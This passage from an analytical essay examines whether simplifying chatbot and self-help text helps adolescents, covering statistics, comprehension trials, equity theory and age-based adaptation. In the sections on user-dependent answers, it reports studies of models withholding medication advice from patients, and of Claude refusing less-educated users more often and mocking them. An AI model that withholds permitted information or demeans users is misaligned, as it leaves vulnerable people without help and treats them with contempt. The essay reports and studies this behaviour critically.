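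The published p-values are too small for helpfulness ratings with a standard deviation of 1.35. With that much variation, the p-value would be about 0.07 for 13- and 14-year-olds, which is not significant, and about 0.04 for 15- to 17-year-olds. Adolescents' ratings might vary less than adults', but the same mismatch appears in another of the study's experiments, which covered all ages. There, asking participants to describe their situation raised helpfulness from 3.22 to 3.31. The published p-value is 0.0192 in the text and 0.0104 in a figure caption, whereas a standard deviation of 1.35 would give about 0.18. One possible explanation is that some people used the tool several times and the tests treated each rating as coming from a different person.

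The estimates below therefore use both approaches. They assume that half of each age group received each version and that ratings vary as much among adolescents as among adults.

| Estimate | From the published p-values | From the published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in all adolescents, with 95% interval | 0.41 (0.21 to 0.61) | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) |
| Interval for adults, if they did not change | −0.13 to 0.13 | −0.19 to 0.19 |
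| Largest adult gain that would not be significant | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Interaction p-value, if adults did not change | Below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Interaction p-value, if adults had that largest gain | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The gain in adolescents as a whole is significant either way. Adolescents probably gained more than adults did, but on the figures in the more cautious column, the difference between the age groups is not significant if adults gained more than about 0.06 of a point.

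The adult result is more informative than most null results, because there were more than twice as many adults as adolescents. Even on the cautious figures, the upper end of the interval for adults is at most 0.38, so they are unlikely to have gained as much as the adolescents appear to have. Adults could still have had a modest benefit or a modest loss. If they gained 0.19, giving everyone the new wording would shrink the gap in helpfulness by a little under half rather than by four-fifths, although adolescents would be just as well off.

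### What in the rewording helped

The instruction to GPT-3 changed both the difficulty and the tone of the suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Adolescents may have understood the reworded suggestions better, or found them less like something a school counsellor would write.

The published examples also add reassurance, which the instruction did not ask for. One reworded suggestion adds "that's okay!" and another describes loneliness as "totally normal". Visitors to the site had already shown a preference for empathic reframes, so a kinder message might have raised ratings even without any change in vocabulary.

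There is also some evidence against simplicity as the explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being* (Sharma, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the study's lead researcher, describes an experiment on the same website in which participants chose among several reframes written by a model. They preferred reframes of medium difficulty to very simple or very complex ones. That result is for visitors in general, and adolescents may differ. Choosing between texts side by side is also different from rating the one you ended up with.

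A four-way experiment could show how much of the gain came from simpler language and how much from a more casual tone. Adolescents would receive the original suggestions, simpler ones in the same tone, more casual ones at the same difficulty, or suggestions with both changes. If simplicity accounted for half of the gain, about 1,300 adolescents would need to complete the experiment to give it an 80% chance of detecting that contribution. Developers need to know the answer because adolescents who want simpler sentences may not want casual praise, such as being told they are awesome.

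### Whether higher ratings mean more benefit

Participants rated their reframes immediately after writing them, and the experiment had no later measurement. A participant could have found a reframe helpful at the time and forgotten it by the next day.

Another trial shows that people can like a text more without clear evidence of any other benefit. *Plain Language vs Standard Format for Youth Understanding of COVID-19 Recommendations*, a randomised trial in 268 young people, most of them from North and South America, compared a plain-language version of health advice with the standard one. Participants preferred the plain version and found it more satisfying and easier to use. Their understanding scores were 5.2 percentage points higher with it, but the interval ran from −1.2 to 11.6, so the true difference could be zero. Their intended behaviour did not differ significantly either. The advice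 concerned a virus rather than a painful thought, but the mental health experiment measured only the kind of outcome that plain language improved here.

Sharma also reports an eight-week trial of the cognitive restructuring tool. Participants received the tool with the model's suggestions, the same tool without them, or only a document explaining the technique. On first use, people with suggestions scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the four ratings combined (p = 0.047). The difference disappeared when measured over the full eight weeks. Depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts with and without the model, but people who had the suggestions practised more often.

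That trial tested whether to offer suggestions, not how to word them, and the youngest age group in its results was 18 to 24. It is still a reason for caution about the simplification result, because it used the same four ratings and the advantage at first use did not last. The young adults were an exception. Those with suggestions rated their reframes 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without did, and reported a much larger improvement in how they felt after the exercise. Adolescents might resemble them, but nobody has followed adolescents for long enough to find out.

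### How far the result carries

The study's high dropout could have distorted this result too, because randomisation keeps the two groups comparable only if similar people stay in each. The casual wording would look better than it was if it drove away adolescents who found it childish, and worse if it kept discouraged adolescents who would otherwise have left. Sharma and colleagues compared completion rates in their experiments on asking about situations and emotions, but they report no such comparison for the rewording.

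All the participants came from one website, where they had gone for help with their mental health. A teenager who mentions a bad day while asking a chatbot about homework may react differently to the same change in tone. The experiment also reworded only a few sentences at a time, whereas a chatbot may produce several paragraphs.

The size of the gain depends on how plainly GPT-3 wrote its original suggestions, and GPT-3 is now several generations old. A current model might write more plainly, leaving less to improve. It might also simplify better, without adding "But you know what?" or doubling the length of a suggestion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change as models improve.

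No replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The thesis repeats the original results without new participants, and its eight-week trial did not vary the wording. The evidence that simpler suggestions help adolescents therefore comes from the ratings of 322 people, about half of whom saw the reworded version.

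## What is lost when text is made easier

Simplification means rewording a text to make it easier to read while trying to keep its meaning. Adolescents on the Mental Health America site found simplified reframes more helpful, but the experiment did not test whether they kept their meaning. The meaning changed in at least one published example, where "I'm still valuable" became "I'm still awesome". Only the original directly contradicts the thought of being worthless.

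### Four ways to make an answer easier

A writer or a language model can shorten sentences, choose more common words, cut content or use a more casual tone. Most rewrites mix these changes. The table shows them made one at a time to an invented answer for someone troubled by negative thoughts, with the Coleman–Liau grade level of each version.

| Change | Answer | Index | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
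| None | Examining the evidence for a negative thought reduces distress for some people, although it is less useful when the thought is accurate. If your mood has been persistently low for more than two weeks, consult a doctor or a counsellor. | 10.8 | |
| Shorter sentences | Examining the evidence for a negative thought reduces distress for some people. It is less useful when the thought is accurate. Has your mood been persistently low for more than two weeks? Consult a doctor or a counsellor. | 9.1 | Very little, but readers must work out for themselves that the last sentence applies only if they answered yes |
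| Commoner words | Checking the facts behind a bad thought makes some people feel better, although it is less useful when the thought is true. If you have felt sad for more than two weeks, see a doctor or a counsellor. | 7.1 | A "bad" thought could be a wicked one, and "sad" may not fit someone who feels numb |
| Less content | Examining the evidence for a negative thought reduces distress. If your mood has been persistently low, consult a doctor. | 12.0 | The technique now seems to work for everyone, and the exception, the two weeks and the counsellor are gone |
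| More casual tone | Try checking the evidence for that negative thought! It helps some people chill out, though not so much when the thought's accurate. And if your mood's been persistently low for over two weeks, maybe chat to a doctor or counsellor. | 9.2 | "Chill out" makes the distress sound minor, and "maybe chat to" weakens the advice to get help |

Cutting content damaged the meaning most, yet it raised the readability index because many of the deleted words were short. A readability score therefore doesn't measure how much a rewrite has left out. Deleting "for some people" could hurt a reader who tries the technique without success and concludes that they did it wrong.

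### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

The best evidence that simplification by a language model helps people understand a text comes from a Google study. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomised 4,563 American adults to read passages in the original wording, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or in both. The 31 passages came from six subject areas, and each multiple-choice question had five options. Participants who read only the simplified version got 48.2% right, compared with 44.3% for those who read only the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about as large when people could not look back at the text.

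Much of the benefit came from passages from medical research papers, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Finance, technology and law gained between 3.5 and 5.5 points. The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so accuracy in the other two areas, biology and literature, must have fallen by about 2 points on average, assuming that each area counted in proportion to its participants. A fall that small could easily be chance. But readers of the simplified biology and literature passages were significantly more confident in their answers, even though there was no sign that they understood the passages better.

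*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no relation between how 50 adults rated summaries of medical evidence and how well they understood them (no correlation was larger than 0.08). Each person read three summaries by experts and then three that a model had tailored to questions they had asked it. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 to 9.83 with the tailored summaries, although practice may have helped, since everyone read the experts' versions first. The paper also cites an earlier study in which readers rated human-written and model-written summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better.

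The higher helpfulness ratings on the Mental Health America site are therefore weak evidence that adolescents understood more. The trial closest to self-help in subject has the same problem. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 Korean adults either the manufacturer's description of a digital treatment for insomnia or smoking, or a version simplified by GPT-4o. Participants' ratings of their understanding of the insomnia treatment rose by 0.32 points on a 0-to-4 scale with the simplified text and by 0.04 with the original. The researchers asked no factual questions to check that understanding, and the simplified text also had a clearer layout, which may have contributed to the rise.

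Less educated readers may gain the most from simpler text. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's simplified summaries of court opinions were more likely to identify the court's decision than those who read human experts' summaries. Readers who had not attended college found GPT-4's versions especially clear. Similarly, adolescents on the Mental Health America site appeared to benefit more than adults.

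Few of these trials provide direct evidence about adolescents. Guidroz and colleagues excluded under-18s, and the youngest people in the Korean trial were 19. *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* reports a trial of simplified texts about childhood asthma, but medical professionals and caregivers rated the texts instead of children. They gave the simplified and expert-written versions similar ratings.

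### Lost connections, errors and dropped caveats

Splitting the first sentence of the invented answer removed "although", which showed how the exception related to the claim. Links like this give a text cohesion, as does repeating a word or idea from one sentence to the next, which researchers call referential cohesion.

*Simplifying Middle-Grade Texts Using AI Extensions*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, tested what happens to cohesion when teachers use AI to simplify school texts. The researchers used Brisk Teaching, a browser extension, to rewrite 150 eighth-grade texts for sixth and fourth grade. The simplified texts used words that were more concrete and that children typically learn at a younger age. Their sentences also had less material before the main verb, which probably makes them easier to follow, but referential cohesion fell.

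No pupils read these texts, so the harm to comprehension is a prediction. It rests on research from the 1990s by Danielle McNamara and colleagues, who found that the best text depends on what the reader already knows. Readers with little background knowledge rely most on cohesion because they can't fill the gaps themselves. A 13-year-old who has never heard of thinking traps could therefore struggle with a rewrite that uses easy words but leaves out links between ideas. In *Natural Language Processing as a Scalable Method for Evaluating Educational Text Personalization*, Huynh and McNamara have since had four language models write versions for people with high or low knowledge and reading skill, but those readers were hypothetical.

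Models also make factual errors when they simplify. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies in which models rewrote the results of medical scans for patients. Patients and other lay readers rated the original reports 2.16 out of 5 for understandability and the rewritten ones 4.04. The error rate was 7.2%. The rate of errors serious enough to affect care was 0.9%, but that figure comes from only two studies. Most of the 38 studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and current models may do better.

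A model can introduce errors when it adds an explanation that the original lacked. *FactPICO* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 inserted more false details into plain-language summaries of medical trials than Alpaca, a weaker model whose summaries were less simple. In tests by Chan and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.2 was more reliable when it stuck to the source. The original research supported about 98% of the claims it simplified, or 95% when the model also had a profile of the reader. An automated checker could confirm only 64% of the explanations it added, or 51% with a profile. The checker had only five short research extracts to use, so an unconfirmed explanation may still be true, but a reader has even less to check it against.

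Omissions and exaggerations are harder to count. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) lists lost nuance and altered strength of claims among the risks, and recommends that experts correct a model's version before publication. But researchers do not always treat omission as a fault. Entrants in a 2026 competition, described in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), were asked to detect content that models had wrongly added, but also to remove "unnecessary statistical detail" when simplifying medical reviews. Whether a detail is unnecessary depends on the decision the reader has to make. "For some people" is a vague statistic, but removing it from the invented answer made a possible outcome sound certain.

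### Whether some people already get worse answers

Chatbots may simplify an answer or leave things out without anyone telling them to. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models answered clinicians as colleagues but gave caregivers and patients hedged, simplified advice. The clearest example was lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table gives the share of answers that recommended it.

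| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |

Patients could usually get the information, but only if they knew to ask about medication. The clinician's version of a case always named the diagnosis and the patient's version often did not, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. When Flathers and colleagues gave models a list of drugs to score from −3 to +3, the 20 models that had never suggested lisdexamfetamine to patients unprompted scored it 2.2 for the patient's version and 2.0 for the clinician's.

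Some caution towards patients is reasonable, because a person who describes losing control over eating may have bulimia or anorexia, for which the drug carries significant risks. A model could still mention that medication exists and that a doctor would need to confirm the diagnosis first. The study did not vary the patients' ages, so it cannot show whether adolescents are told even less.

An older experiment found that a user's background could affect accuracy as well as detail. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or someone whose first language was not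 English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. The users' biographies were stereotyped, which may have exaggerated the effect, and the researchers did not test the effect of age. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

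The nearest later evidence is *Lost in Translation* (2026), which examined users' fluency in English. Models kept their grammar correct whatever the user wrote, but questions that were poorly organised or used a narrow vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. Adolescents, who write more simply, may therefore already get plainer answers than adults. If their questions are also disorganised, the answers may be harder to follow despite the simple words.

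### When effort is part of the benefit

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulty" for effort that makes learning feel harder but helps people remember more. Removing this effort can lead people to rate an exercise more highly while learning less from it.

In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two passages, using a language model, taking notes, or doing both. Three days later, pupils understood and remembered more of a passage if they had taken notes, with or without the model, than if they had used the model alone. Yet most preferred the model to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. No group only read the passages, so the experiment can't show whether using the model was worse than reading alone.

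*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which adults answered five reading comprehension questions, either with GPT-5 available or with no help, and then three more alone. The group that lost access to GPT-5 got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the group that never had it. The group that lost access also skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

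The same researchers found smaller or similar losses in two experiments with fractions. In one of them, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The tests also came straight after the help ended, so the loss might not last.

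Working out what "persistently" means does not teach adolescents to question a negative thought, and easier wording may leave them more energy for the exercise. Writing a reframe is useful practice, though, and simpler wording could lead more adolescents to skip it if suggestions that sound like their own writing are easier to accept without thinking.

A trial could test this by randomising adolescents to receive original suggestions, simplified suggestions, or simplified hints that leave them to write the reframe themselves. A month later, each would reframe a new negative thought without help, and raters who did not know the group assignments would judge the reframes. If simplified suggestions produced the highest ratings on the first day but worse unaided reframes than hints a month later, the likely reason would be that suggestions had required less effort from the adolescents. Comparing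 the original and simplified suggestions would show whether wording alone had a lasting effect. The trial would need about 400 adolescents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

### Simplifying without losing content

The invented answer can be made much easier without dropping anything:

"Some people feel better when they check the facts behind a painful thought. Checking helps less when the thought is true. If you have felt low most of the time for more than two weeks, see a doctor or a counsellor."

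This version has an index of 6.4, more than four grades below the original, and is one word longer. Starting the second sentence with "This" instead of "Checking" would lower the index by another 0.6 but remove a repeated word that helps the reader connect the two sentences.

A developer could automate the comparison between the simplified text and the original. Guidroz and colleagues had one model split each original text into individual claims, find each claim in the rewrite, and list anything missing, distorted or added. Over 824 rounds, they used the error scores and readability scores to refine the instructions for simplifying. They penalised a missing claim half as much as a false addition. In a mental health answer, the missing claim might be the advice to see a doctor, so a developer would need to set the penalties according to the harm each error could cause.

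If a rewrite fails the check, the chatbot can keep the original wording. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025) argues that an unchanged text may be better for the reader than a harmful simplification. A chatbot could also let users highlight a difficult passage and see an easier version beside it, as Guidroz and colleagues propose for web pages. An adolescent could then compare the two, and would still have the original if the rewrite left something out.

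Keeping every claim and explaining the difficult words can make an answer longer, as Alabed and colleagues found with some radiology reports. A distressed teenager may not finish a long reply, so it would help to put the most urgent advice first. The chatbot can then give hints for the exercise one at a time, much as ChatGPT's Study Mode does with schoolwork.

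## Closing a gap and helping adolescents are different aims

Sharma and colleagues say their rewording experiment improved equity, which they assess by comparing average outcomes between groups. But a gap between adolescents and adults can close because adolescents do better or because adults do worse, and adolescents can do much better without the gap closing. Whether a change counts as an improvement therefore depends on whether "equity" means closing the gap or helping adolescents.

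### Three aims called equity

An egalitarian wants people to have equal outcomes. A prioritarian gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A sufficientarian wants everyone to have enough and doesn't object to inequality above that level.

Suppose a charity can spend its self-help budget in three ways. The invented scores below measure well-being out of 100, and a score of 60 is enough to cope with daily life. There are as many adolescents as adults, and everyone in each group has the same score.

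| Policy | Adolescents | Adults | Gap | Egalitarian's rank | Prioritarian's rank | Sufficientarian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a basic leaflet for everyone | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2= |
| B: most of the money on adolescents | 55 | 58 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2= |
| C: most of the money on adults | 48 | 66 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The egalitarian looks only at the gap. The prioritarian rejects A because it is worse for both groups than B or C. Choosing B over C gives adolescents 7 more points and adults 8 fewer, so the prioritarian prefers B if a point for adolescents counts at least 15% more than a point for adults.

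The sufficientarian in this example counts how many people reach 60, and only the adults under C do. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give a case where counting this way makes sense. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are 40 units. Everyone would die with equal shares of four, while unequal shares could save eight people.

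Priority for the worse off is easy to confuse with equality, because helping the worse off usually narrows a gap. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe because of their own altitude and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A prioritarian, who gives priority to the worse off, would help a distressed adolescent just as urgently if there were no happier adults. Being under 18 is not in itself a reason for priority, so a prioritarian would help a desperate adult before a mildly unhappy 15-year-old.

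### The levelling-down objection

Moving from policy B to policy A would remove the gap by making adolescents 10 points worse off and adults 13 points worse off. This is called levelling down. In an extreme example that Parfit uses against egalitarians, half of a population is blind, and blinding the other half would make everyone equal but help nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that blinding them would be an improvement in one respect, which many people find impossible to believe.

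The objection is that there would be nothing good about blinding people. Most egalitarians also care about well-being, so they can say that it would be far worse overall, but that doesn't answer the objection. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory has to be right about which facts make an outcome better, as well as about which outcome is better overall. Some egalitarians avoid the problem by holding that there is a reason to reduce inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off.

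Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the implication instead. Temkin argues that the objection gets its force from an assumption called the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Temkin offers counterexamples. A world in which the wicked prosper seems worse than one in which they don't, even if good people fare equally well in both. A generation that uses up the world's resources may also change which children are born later. Those children might have hard lives that are still worth living. Since they would not otherwise have existed, using up the resources is worse for none of them, yet it still seems worse than conserving them.

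Temkin does not support blinding people to make them equal. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." The counterexamples weaken the Slogan, but they don't show that equality is valuable in itself.

Neither a prioritarian nor an egalitarian who also cares about well-being would make a chatbot's answers worse for adults when no adolescent gains. They could disagree about a change in which adolescents gained 1 point and adults lost 3. The prioritarian would accept it only if the adolescents' point counted more than three times as much as each point the adults lost. The egalitarian would have a further reason to accept it, because the gap would shrink by 4 points.

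### How machine-learning systems level down

Developers of machine-learning systems often measure fairness as a gap between groups, and a system that minimises the gap can unintentionally level down, making results worse for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer, which misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers could relabel as high risk the Black patients whose low-risk label was least certain. Some would have unnecessary scans, but doctors would catch more cancers.

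Further relabelling would eventually cause too many false alarms. The developers could still close the rest of the gap by switching some white patients from high risk to low risk. That would help no Black patient, and doctors would miss cancers in white patients that they would otherwise have found.

Developers ask standard fairness methods to equalise rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the methods raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell which group gained or lost.

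Their alternative, "levelling up", sets a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 70% of cancers in each. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help meet that minimum. Levelling up usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because the system has to change predictions it was more confident about. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that lets developers set such minimums.

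Later work found levelling down in a commercial system. After a settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads, to reduce differences between groups in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the differences measured under the settlement. The system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the goal of equality but adding a minimum for each group, which rules out reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off.

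*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that some losses are unavoidable when resources are limited. A clinic with 100 follow-up appointments can't give more to one group without giving fewer to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept levelling down as a temporary protest. For example, Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences to press for same-sex marriage.

Neither exception applies to simpler wording. Giving adolescents simpler answers doesn't make adults' answers worse, because a model can easily write both versions. A conflict arises only if the developer gives everyone the same version, since some adults in the rewording experiment wanted less casual language.

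Requiring a minimum average for each group can still leave many people below that minimum. Hertweck and colleagues describe a group whose average meets a threshold even though 95% of its members fall just short, because the other 5% are far above it. On the Mental Health America site, rewording raised adolescents' average helpfulness rating above 3, the midpoint of the scale, but the average doesn't show how many of them found their reframe helpful.

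### Programmes that widen gaps while helping people

Public health researchers use the term intervention-generated inequality for a gap that grows because a programme helps better-off people more. In *What Types of Interventions Generate Inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues (2013) found some evidence that media campaigns widen health gaps between social groups and that higher tobacco prices narrow them. A campaign depends on people noticing the advice and being able to act on it, which is often easier for those with more money and education.

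A programme can widen the gap between adults and adolescents even if it works equally well for everyone who completes it. Suppose an app raises well-being by 5 points, but only in people who finish it, and half of adults and a quarter of adolescents finish. Among everyone offered the app, adults gain an average of 2.5 points and adolescents 1.25. The gap grows by 1.25 points, although adolescents are better off. Removing the app would return the gap to its old size, but both groups would lose their gains.

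In *Fair Society, Healthy Lives* (2010), a review of health inequalities in England, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot recommended "proportionate universalism", which means offering services to everyone and providing more to people with greater disadvantages. Health in England improves with each step up the social scale, so a service for the poorest alone would miss many other people whose health is also worse than it could be.

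The ratings on the Mental Health America site resemble Marmot's gradient, since they rose gradually with age and people aged 18 to 24 also gave below-average ratings for helpfulness. Help reserved for under-18s would miss these young adults. Applied to self-help, proportionate universalism would mean clear wording for all users and more explanation or practice for those who struggle.

### Whether equity gains cost adolescents anything

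The worry that equity harms adolescents depends on three premises: the gap narrowed, adolescents lost something, and the same change caused both.

The rewording experiment supports the first premise, at least for helpfulness. Its averages contradict the second, because adolescents' helpfulness ratings rose by about 0.4 of a point and adults had no measurable loss. No other rating fell significantly among adolescents, although the experiment was too small to rule out modest losses in memorability or learnability. The third premise is an explanation for a loss that the experiment did not detect.

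Simple arithmetic also limits when the worry can be true:

change in gap = change in adults' average − change in adolescents' average

If adolescents' average falls and the gap still narrows, adults' average must have fallen further. For example, adolescents might lose 0.1 of a point and adults 0.3. The experiment found no such pattern, but adolescents could be worse off in ways that comparing two averages would miss.

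Strong readers may lose while weaker readers gain. Suppose 70% of adolescents find the original suggestions hard to read, and simpler wording raises their average rating from 2.6 to 3.3. The other 30% read well and find the new version childish, so their average falls from 3.2 to 2.9. The overall average rises from 2.78 to 3.18, almost exactly what the experiment found among 13- and 14-year-olds. The experiment's averages are compatible with a loss for nearly a third of adolescents, although nothing in the results suggests this happened.

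Researchers couldn't detect this loss from the spread of ratings either, because if the standard deviation was 1.35 with the original wording, it would be about 1.33 with the new one. They would need to measure reading ability before assigning the wording, then compare the effect in strong and weak readers. Detecting a 0.3-point loss among the strong readers with 80% probability would take about 2,100 adolescents, more than six times as many as took part. As an easier but less precise first step, Sharma and colleagues could check whether adolescents who had written more complex thoughts gained less.

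Adolescents could also lose while a different gap narrows. Suppose a developer simplifies suggestions to help people with little schooling, a group that includes adolescents, and gets these results:

| Group | People | Original rating | Reworded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 50 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Adults with little schooling | 50 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Adults with more schooling | 100 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

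The average for people with little schooling rises from 2.8 to 3.0, so the education gap narrows from 0.6 to 0.4. But adolescents are worse off, and the gap between them and adults doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Only a breakdown by age within each level of schooling would show this.

Sharma and colleagues published outcomes separately by age and by education. Age and schooling were closely linked in their sample, so the age gap and the education gap would tend to move together. A general chatbot has many more adult users with little schooling, so its gaps could easily move in opposite directions.

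In a third case, a programme raises the overall average while adolescents fall behind. If adolescents make up 20% of users and lose 0.2 of a point while adults gain 0.5, the average for all users rises by 0.36. This is intervention-generated inequality in which adolescents also end up worse off than before. They lose because the developer looked only at the overall average, not because a gap was narrowed. If adolescents had gained 0.1 instead, they would still have fallen behind, but a prioritarian would object only if another policy could have done more for them or for others who were badly off.

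Researchers can detect a change in the gap between age groups by reporting the treatment effect for each group and testing for an interaction. In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, with 2,165 participants, the option to ask for more specific suggestions increased the average fall in emotional intensity from 1.77 to 2.19 points. They report that gain for all ages together, and only 39% of those offered the option used it. If adolescents used it less than adults did, the feature could have widened the gap.

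All three examples concern ratings that people gave right after the exercise. An adolescent who never saw a useful caveat, or who gave up some privacy to get a different answer, might still rate the answer highly. Finding those losses requires comparing what each group was told and what personal data the company collected.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should publish each group's average with and without the change, and a confidence interval for the difference. Readers can't work out the averages from the gap between groups, since a gap of 0.1 could mean ratings of 3.9 and 4.0, or of 1.9 and 2.0.

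The report should also give the standard deviation within each group, the share of people with poor results (such as a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2), and the dropout rate for each version. Hertweck and colleagues suggest tracking the average outcome of the worst-off 5% in each group, since a single worst-off person may be an outlier. In an experiment the size of the rewording trial, that would be only about eight adolescents for each version. The worst-off quarter, about 40 adolescents, would give a steadier figure.

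Results by reading ability and schooling are also worth publishing. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose the subgroups and decide how large a loss would count against the change, to guard against chance findings.

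## Adapting wording to age or to the reader

Sharma and colleagues raised adolescents' ratings without needing to know anyone's age. A developer who believes that simpler wording helps adolescents could likewise simplify a chatbot's text for all users, or could try to identify the people who need easier text.

### Four policies and three hard cases

A chatbot can simplify its wording for everyone without knowing anything about the user, but simplifying only for users flagged as minors requires an estimate of age. It could also match the reading level of the user's messages, which are available in every text chat, or let users choose, which works only if they notice the option. The table shows how each policy treats three people for whom an age rule works badly.

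| Policy | 16-year-old who reads at university level | Adult with little schooling | Adult writing in a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify for everyone | Easier text than they need | Easier text | Easier text, needed or not |
| Simplify for flagged minors | Easier text than they need | The original, unless the system mistakes them for a minor | The original, unless the system mistakes them for a minor |
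| Match the user's writing | Demanding text if they write formally, easy text if they type as they would to a friend | Probably easier text | Easier text, even if they read English well |
| Let the user choose | The original, if they prefer it | Easier text, if they find the option | Easier text, or an answer in their first language |

Flagging minors gives the teenager and the adult with little schooling the wrong version even when the system judges both their ages correctly.

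### The argument for using age

The case for setting wording by age has three premises: age predicts how easy a text needs to be, the chatbot can know the user's age, and acting on it does more good than harm.

Age must predict reading ability to some extent, since a 13-year-old has had less schooling than most adults, but many adults also read poorly. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, tests adults' literacy on a 500-point scale. In its *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, people aged 25 to 34 scored 15 points higher than those aged 45 to 54, whereas graduates scored 76 points higher than adults who had not finished upper secondary school. Foreign-born adults who spoke another language at home scored 38 points below native-born adults. Across the OECD, 27% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, meaning they had difficulty with basic written information.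 The share in the United States was also 27%, up from 18% in 2012, according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025).

If minors made up 10% of a chatbot's users and the adults read as well as the American adult population, adults with low literacy would make up 24% of users. A rule that identified every minor and simplified text only for them would then miss about 70% of the people who needed easier text, even if every minor needed it. Chatbot users probably read better than the average adult, which would lower that figure, but the rule would still miss many people who needed easier text.

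The second premise is doubtful if the chatbot has only the conversation to go on. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old or a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 identified it as the teenager's in 33 of 36 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42. When the models had to estimate the writer's age without the three options, none came within three years in more than a third of attempts. For five of the six models, high confidence did not indicate a correct answer.

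These figures show that some models treat formal writing as a sign of adulthood. Lee used only three texts and chose them to contradict the stereotype, so we can't infer how often models misjudge teenagers in general. If a chatbot guesses age from style and then sets its wording by age, the formal 17-year-old gets demanding text because of how they write, so the chatbot might as well respond to the style directly.

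Earlier conversations might give better clues. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) planted indirect evidence of users' ages and other traits in old chats, then made new requests for which those traits mattered, such as one for a workout routine. In the hardest cases, which included all those about age, the best memory system they tested put the relevant chat among its top five results only about 3% of the time. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing old chats that had little in common with the new request. A company can avoid the problem by attaching an age estimate to the account, although that estimate will sometimes be wrong.

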